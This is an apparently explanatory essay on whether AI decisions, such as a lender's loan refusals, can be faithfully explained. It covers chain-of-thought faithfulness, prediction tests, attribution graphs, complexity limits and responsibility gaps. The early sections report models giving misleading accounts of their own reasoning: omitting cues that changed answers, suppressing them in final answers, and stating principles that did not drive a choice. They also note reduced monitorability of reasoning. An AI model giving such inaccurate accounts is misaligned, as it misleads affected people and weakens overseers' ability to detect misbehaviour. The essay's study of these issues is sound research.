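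DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice its 2025 figure, but this isn't evidence of improvement because Young used more explicit cues and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. The differences between cues are more informative because they come from one experiment. Models acknowledged a cue about unauthorised access to the answers 79.4 percent of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9 percent, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5 percent. If a lender's model behaved similarly, its reasoning would often fail to mention that a senior officer's advice had influenced the decision.

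The applicant may see only the final answer, and so would usually not learn about the cue. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the cue, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young takes the gap to suggest that models suppress information that appears in their reasoning. But many final answers may have given few reasons of any kind, since the prompt was to select exactly one option.

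These rates also depend heavily on who or what decides whether an account acknowledges the cue. Young (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. A keyword search found acknowledgment in 74.4 percent of cases, a keyword search followed by a panel of three language models in 82.6 percent, and the single judge in 69.7 percent. The largest disagreement was over the professor's opinion, where the combined method counted 1,978 of 2,034 cases as acknowledging the cue and the single judge counted 1,097. These two methods agreed on 56 percent of those cases, and would have agreed on about 54 percent by chance, given how often each counted an acknowledgment.

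The two methods measured different things. A keyword search accepts any mention of the cue, while the single judge had to decide whether the answer depended on it. If the lender's model wrote that an officer had advised refusal but that it had judged the file on its merits, a keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement, even though the statement would be false about what caused the refusal. The choice of method also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the combined method and seventh under the single judge.

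### Reasoning that matters without mentioning the cue

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the cue-mention test is too strict, because a chain of thought that omits the cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across a large network, and describing it in a few sentences means leaving things out. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on questions that take several steps of reasoning. In every setting, at least 80 percent of the chains of thought did not mention the cue that had changed the answer.

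They then applied two reasoning-edit tests to those failures. In the first, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. In the second, they adjusted the model's parameters to make it unlearn one reasoning step, and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without writing any reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought they could test this way contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. The models ranked differently on the two tests, with Gemma-3-4b doing better on the first and worse on the second.

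These results show that a chain of thought can affect the answer without mentioning the cue, but they don't show that it gives the right reason. Zaman and Srivastava also found evidence that a cue can act partly through reasoning that doesn't mention it. The officer's advice might lead the lender's model to write at length about the lack of collateral, and that text might then lead to a refusal. The reasoning would help cause the refusal, but the applicant still wouldn't know that the officer's advice had prompted it.

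Another of their experiments tests whether a model mentions the cue if it gets more attempts. They generated 128 chains of thought for each question and kept the $n$ that ended in the suggested answer. If $c$ of these mention the cue, the probability that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen ones does so is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

When the cue was the professor's opinion, this measure reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4b at 16 attempts, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. It hardly rose when the cues were in the metadata or in visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness about the professor's opinion is incompleteness.

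That inference is weaker than it looks, because repeated attempts make at least one mention more likely even when each attempt has only a small chance of one. If each chain of thought had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the cue, the probability of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 0.89. An examiner could reasonably ask a model for its reasons 16 times, but an applicant usually gets one letter. If that letter leaves out the officer's advice, it omits a cause by the standard above, even if other letters the model might have written would have included it.

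### Predicting altered decisions from the account

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from prediction tests. Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also created altered versions of the questions, mostly using real records that differed from the original in at most two features, to avoid artefacts such as medically impossible patients. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to the altered question, with and without access to its explanation of the original answer.

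Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations improved the predictions. The normalised gain ranged from 11 to 36.5 percent, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. Raw accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The conclusion was the same when the researchers used chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

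Any sensible explanation might help a reader predict a model's behaviour, even if the model has no privileged knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with a model's own explanations and 31.7 percent with another's. This supports the claim that models have some privileged knowledge of their own processing. But the substitutes achieved roughly nine tenths of the gain in every family, so most of the benefit does not depend on that knowledge.

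Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors gave the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so the principle it gave as its reason cannot have settled the first choice.

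The gain also varies widely by subject, from 6 percent on moral dilemmas to 42.8 percent on diabetes. Gains fall below 100 percent partly because models sometimes answer the same question differently, which no explanation could predict. But for Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor of its usual answers would have reached a gain of 77.8 percent, while the measured gain was 35.6 percent. Mayne and colleagues say their score measures the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. A lender could use it to choose between models, but a good average would not show whether a particular refused applicant had received one of the misleading explanations.

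A model's explanations of its own answers may help people less than they help artificial predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports that when 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions, explanations raised the number of correct predictions from 430 to 444 out of 700, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In the same research, which also covered two other models, strong language models acting as judges improved by about 15 percentage points and weak ones by about 30. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may explain themselves better. Still, an applicant who reads such an explanation could become much more confident without understanding the decision much better.

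Results also depended on how researchers altered the questions. People improved by six percentage points when the altered question included extra background facts, and did slightly worse when GPT-3.5 wrote it. Predictors also need careful instructions. The prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a warning that the model makes mistakes, so working out the correct answer is not a reliable way to predict its reply.

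Most of these experiments gave the models no clear incentive to hide their reasons, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold if the models had one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means roughly that overseers were less able to detect misbehaviour by reading it.

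### Comparing the reasoning with the internal computation

With white-box access, researchers can compare a chain of thought with an attribution graph, which maps the internal features that led to an output. If Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, its graph would be evidence against that claim, even though the answer was correct.

In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) automate a comparison of this kind. For each sentence of the reasoning, their method picks a few informative tokens and traces a small attribution graph from them. It also records how the model represents the sentence at one of the model's middle layers. The method then builds two diagrams of how the sentences relate to one another, one from the attribution graphs and one from the recorded representations.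 If the distance between the diagrams exceeds a threshold, it classifies the reasoning as unfaithful.

The method correctly classified between 69 and 78 percent of cases in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reasoned about logic, general facts, mathematics or biology. It was more accurate than the other methods tested on all four datasets. Tests that removed reasoning steps scored between 37 and 72 percent, tests that inserted mistakes between 46 and 72 percent, and a language model that judged the text alone between 53 and 74 percent.

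Even the best method was therefore wrong about at least one case in five. Human annotators had labelled the unfaithful chains of thought, mainly by looking for reasoning that justified an answer chosen beforehand or steps that did not connect. Annotators cannot see whether this happened inside the model, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with their judgement. The method also transferred poorly between mathematics and the other subjects, so a lender would probably need to train it on labelled examples of its own decisions.

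Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, use attribution graphs to detect whether a reasoning step is correct, rather than whether it is faithful. If the lender's model misreads an income and refuses the loan for that reason, a chain of thought that repeats the mistake is incorrect but faithful. They train a classifier on summaries of the structure of each step's graph, such as how many features are active and how densely they connect. They too used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one with probability 0.92 for arithmetic, 0.76 for logical expressions and 0.70 for school mathematics problems; chance would be 0.5. To catch 95 percent of the wrong steps in the school problems, the classifier would also have to flag about 80 percent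 of the correct ones.

When Shen and colleagues used this method to judge faithfulness, it was right in 63 percent of cases on one dataset and 68 percent on another, and ran out of memory on the other two. Zhao and colleagues say their method takes too much computation for routine use. Both methods also need access to the model's internal activity, so a lender that rents a closed model could not run either on its own loan refusals.

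## The view that some decisions cannot be faithfully explained

Every method described so far sometimes fails. Local surrogates change with the width of the region, attribution graphs contain error nodes, and some of the reasons language models give mislead every reader. Better methods might remove these failures, but some researchers argue that part of the problem is permanent, because a system can be so complex that no explanation short enough for a person to follow would be faithful to it.

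The best-known version of the argument is in Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Suppose an institution explains a complex model with a simple one. The explanation is wrong in any case where the two models disagree, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of those cases. If the models never disagree, the institution could use the simple one alone. Rudin concludes that when the stakes are high, institutions should use models that people can understand directly, such as short lists of rules.

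Two further claims would strengthen this argument: that simplifying a complex system always loses information, and that a good explanation may exist but be too hard to compute.

### Opacity that no expert could remove

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who lacks the knowledge. Under shallow opacity, the affected person does not know how the system reached its output, but the institution could find out and tell her. Under standard opacity, the experts do not know either, and under deep opacity they could not know.

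Müller's argument for deep opacity concerns data. An analyst asked whether a dataset is anonymous can establish what a particular method extracts from it today, but not what a later method might extract or what combining it with another dataset would reveal. Organisations have released databases they considered safe, and other people have then found ways to identify the individuals in them. He infers that even a perfect expert cannot say what a dataset might reveal, so nobody can give properly informed consent to its use.

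This is a good argument about privacy, but it does not apply to a single refusal. The applicant is asking how a fixed model produced an output from a recorded input, and no future dataset can change the answer. Deep opacity matters more for a follow-up question, such as whether a postcode cited in the explanation was a proxy for her ethnicity. Answering that depends on data the lender may not have.

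Even for privacy, what experts can know depends on the system's design. Müller describes differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about an individual. In one version, each person tosses a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or at random. The totals remain useful, but a single recorded answer reveals little about the person who gave it. An organisation that collects data this way knows in advance that the noise limits what later analyses can reveal. Rudin similarly wants institutions to design their systems to avoid opaque decisions.

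### What a shorter explanation must get wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, tries to prove that simplification loses information. An AI system is a function $f$, and an explanation is a simpler function $g$ that approximates it. The complexity $K(g)$, known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $g$. The explanation error at a complexity budget $k$ is then

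$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \inf_{K(g)\,\le\,k} \mathcal{E}(f, g)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is either the average error over the inputs or the largest error on any input. This is a limit on the best possible explanation, so a poor explanation tool cannot affect it.

Rao's complexity gap theorem states that if $K(g)$ is smaller than $K(f)$ by more than a constant, $g$ and $f$ must disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could not exceed $K(g)$ by more than a constant.

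The theorem is correct, but an examiner can learn little from it about any particular system. $K$ measures the complexity of the function, not of the network that computes it. If a network with a billion weights had learned the approval rule I and (D or C), $K$ would be very small, because a one-line program computes the same function. $K$ is also uncomputable in general, as Rao notes, so an examiner can't calculate it to find out whether a given network is too complex to explain.

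The theorem also guarantees only one disagreement between the explanation and the system. It holds equally for an explanation that is wrong about one possible application in a trillion and for one that is always wrong. Rao derives a lower bound on the worst-case error, which is the explanation's largest error on any single output. If a wrong answer about a refusal counts as an error of 1, the bound is 1, which only means that there is at least one mistake. If the system outputs a risk score that can take any value, an error can be arbitrarily small, so the bound is 0.

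The average error of a simpler explanation can even be zero, if all of the system's complexity lies in how it handles applications that nobody ever submits. Rao claims otherwise, but the proof for this case assumes that a program could add back the missing answers without adding much complexity, which need not be true.

A result about random functions comes closer to showing a real limit. Suppose a lender records 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, and a coin toss sets its answer to each of the 1,048,576 possible applications. Rao states that for nearly every such function, all explanations are wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs unless they are almost as long as the full table of answers. This is false, because a program could store three quarters of the table, give the more common answer for the rest, and be wrong on at most an eighth of the inputs. The proof multiplies the number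 of candidate explanations by the chance that a given one is wrong on less than a quarter of the inputs, but the product is enormous, not tiny as Rao says. With that step corrected, the result holds for explanations up to about 18 percent of the table's length, or some 189,000 bits for this lender. Nobody would read an explanation that long, so some systems lack a short and accurate explanation of their behaviour as a whole.

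### A complex system with simple refusals

An applicant doesn't need an explanation of the whole system. Suppose another lender refuses everyone whose income is below a set limit and uses a coin-toss table for everyone else. This system is extremely complex by Rao's measure, and the complexity gap theorem applies to it. Yet "your income was too low" is a perfectly faithful explanation for every applicant below the limit, matching both the outputs and the program.

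This example is also a counterexample to the simplest form of Rudin's argument. The statement about income is correct for every application it covers, but it can't replace the model because it doesn't cover the others. So a faithful explanation of one decision doesn't necessarily make the complex model redundant. Rudin can still ask how an applicant would know that her explanation is faithful, which is a serious difficulty for neural networks.

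Decisions from the pure coin-toss table are much harder to explain by listing facts that were enough to produce them. If someone fixes 16 of the 20 facts, 16 applications remain possible, and the chance that the other 15 all receive the same result as the applicant's is 1 in 32,768. There are 4,845 ways to choose the 16 facts, so at most about 15 percent of decisions have a sufficient reason with 16 facts or fewer. The other applicants would need a list of at least 17 of the 20 facts.

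The same decisions are very easy to explain by naming a change that would reverse them. Changing any one of the 20 facts has an even chance of reversing the result, so the chance that no single change works is about one in a million. Almost every refusal therefore has a contrastive reason of size 1. The applicant might rightly find it absurd that such a change would get her the loan, but it would. Whether this lender's decisions are explainable depends entirely on which kind of reason she wants.

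### The missing values in Rao's local bound

Rao also has a theorem about local explanations, which seems to show that they are nearly always short. It concerns a risk score that is Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the score by at most $Lr$ for some constant $L$. To describe such a score everywhere to within an error $\delta$, Rao divides the inputs into a grid and stores one value for each cell. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features $d$, although Rao points out that data with 1,000 features may really vary in only about ten independent ways, and then the smaller number matters. Around a single applicant, within a radius $r$, the theorem claims that a description needs only

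$$O\!\left(\log \frac{Lr}{\delta}\right)$$

bits. Rao takes this as a justification for local methods such as LIME and SHAP.

The proof works when the region is small. If $r$ is at most $\delta/L$, the score varies so little within the region that the applicant's own score is close enough for everyone in it. But this is the same as shrinking a surrogate's region until its local loss disappears, and the applicant learns almost nothing from it.

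If the region is larger, Rao covers it with about $(Lr/\delta)^d$ balls, each small enough for one constant. A program then finds the ball that contains a given input and returns its constant. Rao counts the bits needed to specify $r$, $\delta$ and $L$, but not those needed for the constants. The program has to store the constants or compute them from $f$, and computing them would require a description of $f$ inside the explanation. Even with $d$ fixed, as Rao treats it, the number of balls grows as a power of $Lr/\delta$, while the claimed length grows only as the logarithm of $Lr/\delta$. With ten features and a region ten times too wide for a single constant, there are on the order of ten billion constants, while $\log_2 10$ is only about 3.3.

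The theorem cannot be proved for all Lipschitz scores. If the region were wide enough to contain every input, the theorem would imply that even the most intricate score has a very short global description. This is impossible because there are far more scores than short programs to describe them. Some local explanations are short because the score follows a simple pattern near the applicant, but someone has to check this for each decision.

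### The regulatory trilemma

Rao concludes from these results that no regulation can simultaneously achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. A regulator would have to limit how complex systems may be, accept some error in explanations, or accept explanations that people can't understand.

The proof assumes a limit on the complexity that people can understand and considers a model far more complex than that. Rao then says that the error becomes non-negligible as the gap grows, and cites the lower bound on worst-case error. But that bound is the smallest possible mistake about one output, which does not depend on the gap. If "negligible" means no mistakes on any input, the trilemma follows for yes-or-no decisions. If it means few mistakes on average, the trilemma holds for systems like the coin-toss lender, but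 nobody has shown that deployed systems are like that.

Rao's recommendations are more moderate than the trilemma suggests. One is to set explanation requirements by purpose, with each stating the relevant inputs, the tolerable error, the acceptable kind of explanation and the maximum complexity. For a refused applicant, the relevant inputs might be her own file and a few altered versions of it. A regulator could often demand a short, accurate explanation for so few inputs, even if nobody could explain the whole system.

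### Why the best explanation can be hard to find

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may take a lot of computation. If a lender records 50 facts, there are about ten billion ways to choose ten of them as a possible sufficient reason. Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with their size. Researchers usually count a problem as feasible if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

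NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution showing that the answer is yes can be checked quickly, though finding that solution may take very long. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

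Sometimes even checking a solution is hard. Suppose someone claims that ten of the 50 facts are a sufficient reason for a neural network's refusal. One approval with those ten facts unchanged would disprove the claim, but confirming it may mean ruling out about a trillion combinations of the other 40. Checking such a claim is coNP-complete. Finding the smallest sufficient reason requires searching through sets of facts and checking each one this way. That search belongs to a higher class, $\Sigma_2^p$, which contains the problems that would be in NP given an instant solver for NP problems.

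In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) classified several questions about a single decision by computational complexity for three kinds of model. Two of these are the perceptron, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, and the multilayer network, which has further layers between the input and the output. All features in the analysis are binary.

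| Question | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ features reverse the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | polynomial | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a positive result? | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

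The class #P contains counting problems, which researchers believe are even harder. Counting gives the probabilities in a probabilistic sufficient reason. A fast method can closely approximate the count for perceptrons, but under standard assumptions no fast method can do this for multilayer networks.

The lender's rule shows why smallest sufficient reasons are easy to find for perceptrons. The rule I and (D or C) is the same as approving when $2I + D + C$ is at least 3. The refused applicant, who has sufficient income, a past default and no collateral, scores 2. A clean record and collateral would each add 1, while changing her income could only lower the total. To find her smallest sufficient reason, we rank the facts by how much changing them could raise her total, then fix them in that order until no remaining change could bring it to 3. If we fix only the default, collateral could still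 bring the total to 3, so we have to fix the lack of collateral too. The same procedure works with thousands of features, because each feature's effect on the total is independent of the others. In a decision tree, a feature can matter on one branch and not on another, so no single ranking is enough.

Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow and deep networks. They showed that finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, given a further assumption about complexity classes and limits on the size of the weights. They stress that this is a worst-case analysis and not the definitive measure of interpretability.

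Finding an approximately smallest explanation is also hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extended the results to networks with continuous inputs. It proved that if the decision must stay the same under every permitted change to the omitted features, guaranteeing an explanation within a factor of nearly $\sqrt{n}$ of the smallest size is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, where $n$ is the number of features. For an image with 10,000 pixels, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100. If the test instead replaces the omitted features with fixed or random values, guaranteeing a factor of nearly $n$ is still NP-hard, even though that guarantee is hardly better than listing every feature.

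People who want to explain the internal computation face similar obstacles. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analysed the search for small circuits, such as the one researchers found in GPT-2, inside multilayer networks. Many versions of the search are intractable even to approximate, although some more modest versions are tractable.

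### Why one decision can be harder to explain than a whole system

Although probabilistic sufficient reasons allow exceptions, they are often harder to find than sufficient reasons that allow none, because fixing another fact can lower the probability that the decision stands. In the lender's case, fixing the fact that the applicant has sufficient income lowers that probability from 5/8 to 1/4.

In a search for an ordinary sufficient reason, if a set of facts is not enough, the search can skip all its subsets because none of them is enough either. With a threshold of 5/8, income alone fails but the empty set passes, so the search can't safely skip the subsets of a set that fails. This makes a large difference for decision trees. When the decision must be certain, a simple program can quickly find a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped. Arenas and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time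 method can do this for every probability threshold unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time.

They also found exceptions, one of which applies to the lender. The lender's rule is monotone, meaning that a better fact about the applicant never turns an approval into a refusal. A search can discard every fact in her favour, since fixing one can only make refusal less likely. Fixing more of the remaining facts then never lowers the probability of refusal, so dropping them one at a time works again.

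Bassan and colleagues, who defined sufficient and contrastive reasons in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, proved that the difficulty largely disappears for global explanations. Instead of asking how well a set of facts preserves one applicant's result, they average over all applicants:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\Pr\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big)\big]$$

The two quantities behave very differently even for the small lender.

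| Facts held fixed | Probability that her refusal stands | Average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 17/32 |
| income | 1/4 | 13/16 |
| default record | 3/4 | 9/16 |
| income and default record | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| default record and collateral | 1 | 5/8 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

The average never falls when another fact is fixed. It is also supermodular, which means that a fact adds at least as much when more facts are already fixed. Collateral adds 1/32 on its own, 1/16 after income, and 1/8 after income and the default record. Because of these properties, if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, a polynomial-time method can find a global sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped, even for a neural network. It can also approximate the smallest global sufficient reason to within a constant factor. For single decisions, finding a sufficient reason from which nothing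 can be dropped is NP-hard, and no method can guarantee any bounded approximation to the smallest one.

Giving applicants the global explanation just because it is easier to compute would be a mistake. With a threshold of 0.8, the smallest global sufficient reason is income alone, so this applicant would receive the same misleading letter as before.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

A hardness result shows that no method is fast on every possible model and input, but the lender's model may not be one of the difficult ones. The result also matters less when there are few features. A computer can test all 1,048,576 possible applications if each has 20 yes-or-no features, but with 60 features there would be about a billion billion.

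For models between these extremes, researchers can use SAT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The general problem is NP-complete, but modern solvers often finish quickly by exploiting the structure of practical problems. Arenas and colleagues encoded the search for probabilistic sufficient reasons in decision trees as a SAT problem and report that solvers could handle practical instances.

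This reply is less convincing for neural networks. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) say in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that finding a provably smallest sufficient reason is infeasible for standard networks, even in toy examples. Methods that guarantee only that no feature can be dropped from the reason are faster, but they need a separate proof for each feature and still work only on relatively small models. The tools that produce these proofs have improved rapidly, so larger models may become feasible.

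Heuristics do produce explanations for large networks, but the explanations differ greatly in size. In the 2025 experiments of Bassan and colleagues, Anchors took an average of 119 seconds to explain one classification of an ImageNet photograph, and its explanations covered 20 percent of the image. Another method, SIS, took 262 seconds and covered 0.15 percent. When the researchers slightly altered the pixels outside the explanation to try to change the classification, it stayed the same for 89 percent of the Anchors explanations and 77 percent of the SIS ones. Neither size can serve as an explainability score for the decision, because nobody knows how close it is to the size of the smallest possible explanation.

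Computational hardness therefore limits what people can prove about an explanation. A heuristic may find a two-fact explanation for the applicant's rejection in a second, but proving that no one-fact explanation exists could take longer than anyone can wait.

### Models built to be explained

The researchers who proved many of these results have also tried to avoid them by changing the model. Bassan and colleagues trained networks to output a sufficient reason along with each prediction. The network first classifies the input and marks the features it considers sufficient. It then classifies the input again with the unmarked features replaced. Training minimises

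$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{faith}} + \xi\,L_{\text{card}}$$

where the first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises a change of answer between the two passes, and the third penalises marking many features.

On ImageNet, the trained network marked an average of 0.46 percent of the image in about a ten-thousandth of a second. Its explanations held up in 81 percent of cases, though the network lost some accuracy. On handwritten digits, they held up in 99 percent. These figures come from attempted attacks, not proofs. The network might also learn to infer the answer from the pattern of replaced features, because it chooses that pattern itself. Training a new model also can't explain refusals that the old model has already made.

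Neural additive models offer proofs by restricting what the network can compute. A separate small network processes each feature, and the model adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

For a yes-or-no decision, the model compares the total with a threshold. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues rank the features by how far changing each one, within a permitted range, could push the total towards the opposite decision. They then use binary search to find the smallest number of top-ranked features that is enough to guarantee the decision. With 1,000 features, this takes about ten proofs after the ranking, compared with 1,000 for earlier methods, whose explanations may also be larger. Essentially the same procedure works for perceptrons.

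People usually interpret additive models by plotting each small network's output, but these plots can mislead. In plots for a FICO credit dataset, one feature appeared to guarantee a positive result by itself, but small changes in either of two other features could reverse it. A proof rules out this kind of error. However, additive models can't represent every rule. For example, they can't approve applicants who meet exactly one of two conditions and refuse those who meet both or neither.

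Decision trees are a harder case for Rudin's remedy. They are a standard example of an interpretable model, but finding the smallest sufficient reason for a tree's decision is NP-complete. If an explanation must be the smallest possible, replacing a neural network with a large tree makes the problem easier but doesn't solve it.

However, the path that the applicant's file took through a tree is also an explanation, and it is available without extra computation. At the lender whose program checks the credit record and collateral before income, the file of the man who falls short on all three follows the path "past default, no collateral" to a refusal. His low income is a shorter sufficient reason, but the program never checked it. The path is the better explanation for anyone who wants an account of the actual computation, and finding it doesn't require the NP-complete search.

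In a deep tree, a path might contain 30 facts, many of them irrelevant to the result. A program can quickly remove facts until all those left are needed to guarantee the result, and can quickly find the smallest change that would reverse the refusal. An institution that switches to a decision tree can therefore answer most of an applicant's questions exactly. It may lose this advantage if it combines hundreds of trees to improve accuracy. Researchers have proved hardness results for such ensembles that are similar to those for neural networks.

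## The dispute over whether responsibility requires explanation

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether anyone can be responsible for a harm that follows from an AI system's mistake when nobody can explain why the system made it. Suppose a hospital uses a system to recommend whether patients with chest pain should stay in hospital or go home. Nobody can explain its recommendations, but the hospital uses it because in trials it was wrong about 2 percent of patients, while clinicians working alone were wrong about 5 percent. The system recommends sending a man home and gives no reason. The clinician follows the recommendation, and that night the man has a heart attack that leaves lasting damage.

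Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "responsible". The clinician is blameworthy if the man could fittingly resent her for what she did. She is answerable if he can expect her to give her reasons, whether or not she did anything wrong. The hospital or the developer is legally liable if a court can order it to pay him. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, separate blame from answerability and are mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide answerability further, distinguishing a doctor's inability to explain a diagnosis to her patient from a public body's inability to explain its decisions to citizens. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also add active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm, which engineers neglect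 if they consider only a system's technical benefits.

A hospital may owe compensation even if nobody did anything wrong, and a clinician may show that she deserves no blame by answering every question. Explanation could therefore be necessary for one kind of responsibility but not for the others.

### Knowledge, control and the responsibility gap

Blame has two widely accepted conditions. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, says that a person is responsible only if he knows the particular facts surrounding his action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. Baum and colleagues focus on the knowledge condition, and hold that a person is directly responsible only if she knew or could have known, for example, what she was doing, its probable consequences and her other options. Someone who turns on a light and electrocutes a neighbour because of an unforeseeable fault is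 not to blame. But ignorance doesn't excuse a person who is at fault for being ignorant. If the same person had ignored an electrician's warning, she would be indirectly responsible for the death.

Matthias argues that machines that learn will cause harms for which nobody meets these conditions. He calls the result a responsibility gap, meaning that it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. His argument has these steps:

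1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what to expect, so she answers for what happens in normal use, and the manufacturer answers if the machine departs from the manual.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, in response to surroundings that its makers cannot predict, and it has to make mistakes in order to learn. Its makers therefore cannot predict or prevent a particular mistake.
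4. Often the operator cannot supervise the machine either, because it works too fast, has better information than she does, or replaces an expert who is unavailable.
5. For some harms, then, nobody had enough control, and holding anyone responsible would be unjust.
6. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work, so such harms will continue.

One of his examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images and is intended for places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. A healthy person who receives a false alarm may suffer financially and emotionally, but the programmer has done the best he could. Requiring a pathologist to check each result would defeat the purpose of the machine.

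The third step doesn't apply to the hospital's system if it stopped learning before installation. Opacity can have a similar effect, though, because a developer who can't tell what a fixed network has learned can't predict which patients' cases it will get wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations produced gaps in blame long before machine learning did, because many people each contributed a little to the harm. In their view, opaque systems make it even harder to show that any one person foresaw and controlled the outcome.

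The first step leaves open how specific the prediction has to be, which weakens it. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in a hundred cannot predict which patient will die, but she is to blame if she operates for no good reason. Matthias dismisses statistical prediction in a footnote, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run almost optimally does not guarantee that a given lift will not fail. That is true, but the statistic still bears on whether somebody was justified in taking the risk.

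It is not always a problem if nobody is responsible. Matthias says that when a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and the long signal delay, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. To show that the hospital's case is different, his followers need to explain why the injured man should have someone to blame.

### Explanations for the person who decides

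Baum and colleagues give two such reasons. People who expect blame for a bad decision have an incentive to decide carefully, and people wronged by a decision should be able to demand that someone admit the wrong and make amends. Their example is April, a Black woman whom a fully automated hiring system ranks last because of her race and gender. If nobody is responsible, she is morally in the same position as the victim of a natural disaster, which seems wrong when so many people helped to set up and run the system.

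They conclude that a person should often make the final decision, with the system only advising. They argue that this person can't be properly responsible without an explanation of the advice. Sometimes the system has one piece of information and the person has another, and only the two together show that the advice is terrible. In the hospital, the clinician might know that the man takes a drug that lowers a certain blood test result. If the system had given "normal blood test" as its reason, she could have realised that the result was unreliable. Without the reason, she couldn't connect the two facts, and it seems unfair to blame her for the outcome.

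This argument is strong because average accuracy does not give the clinician what she lacks. However, the argument supports only explanations she can compare with her own knowledge. A diagram of attention heads would not have helped her, and a plausible but false reason might have made her less likely to check. Baum and colleagues favour explanations in terms of reasons and discuss whether and how AI systems could provide them.

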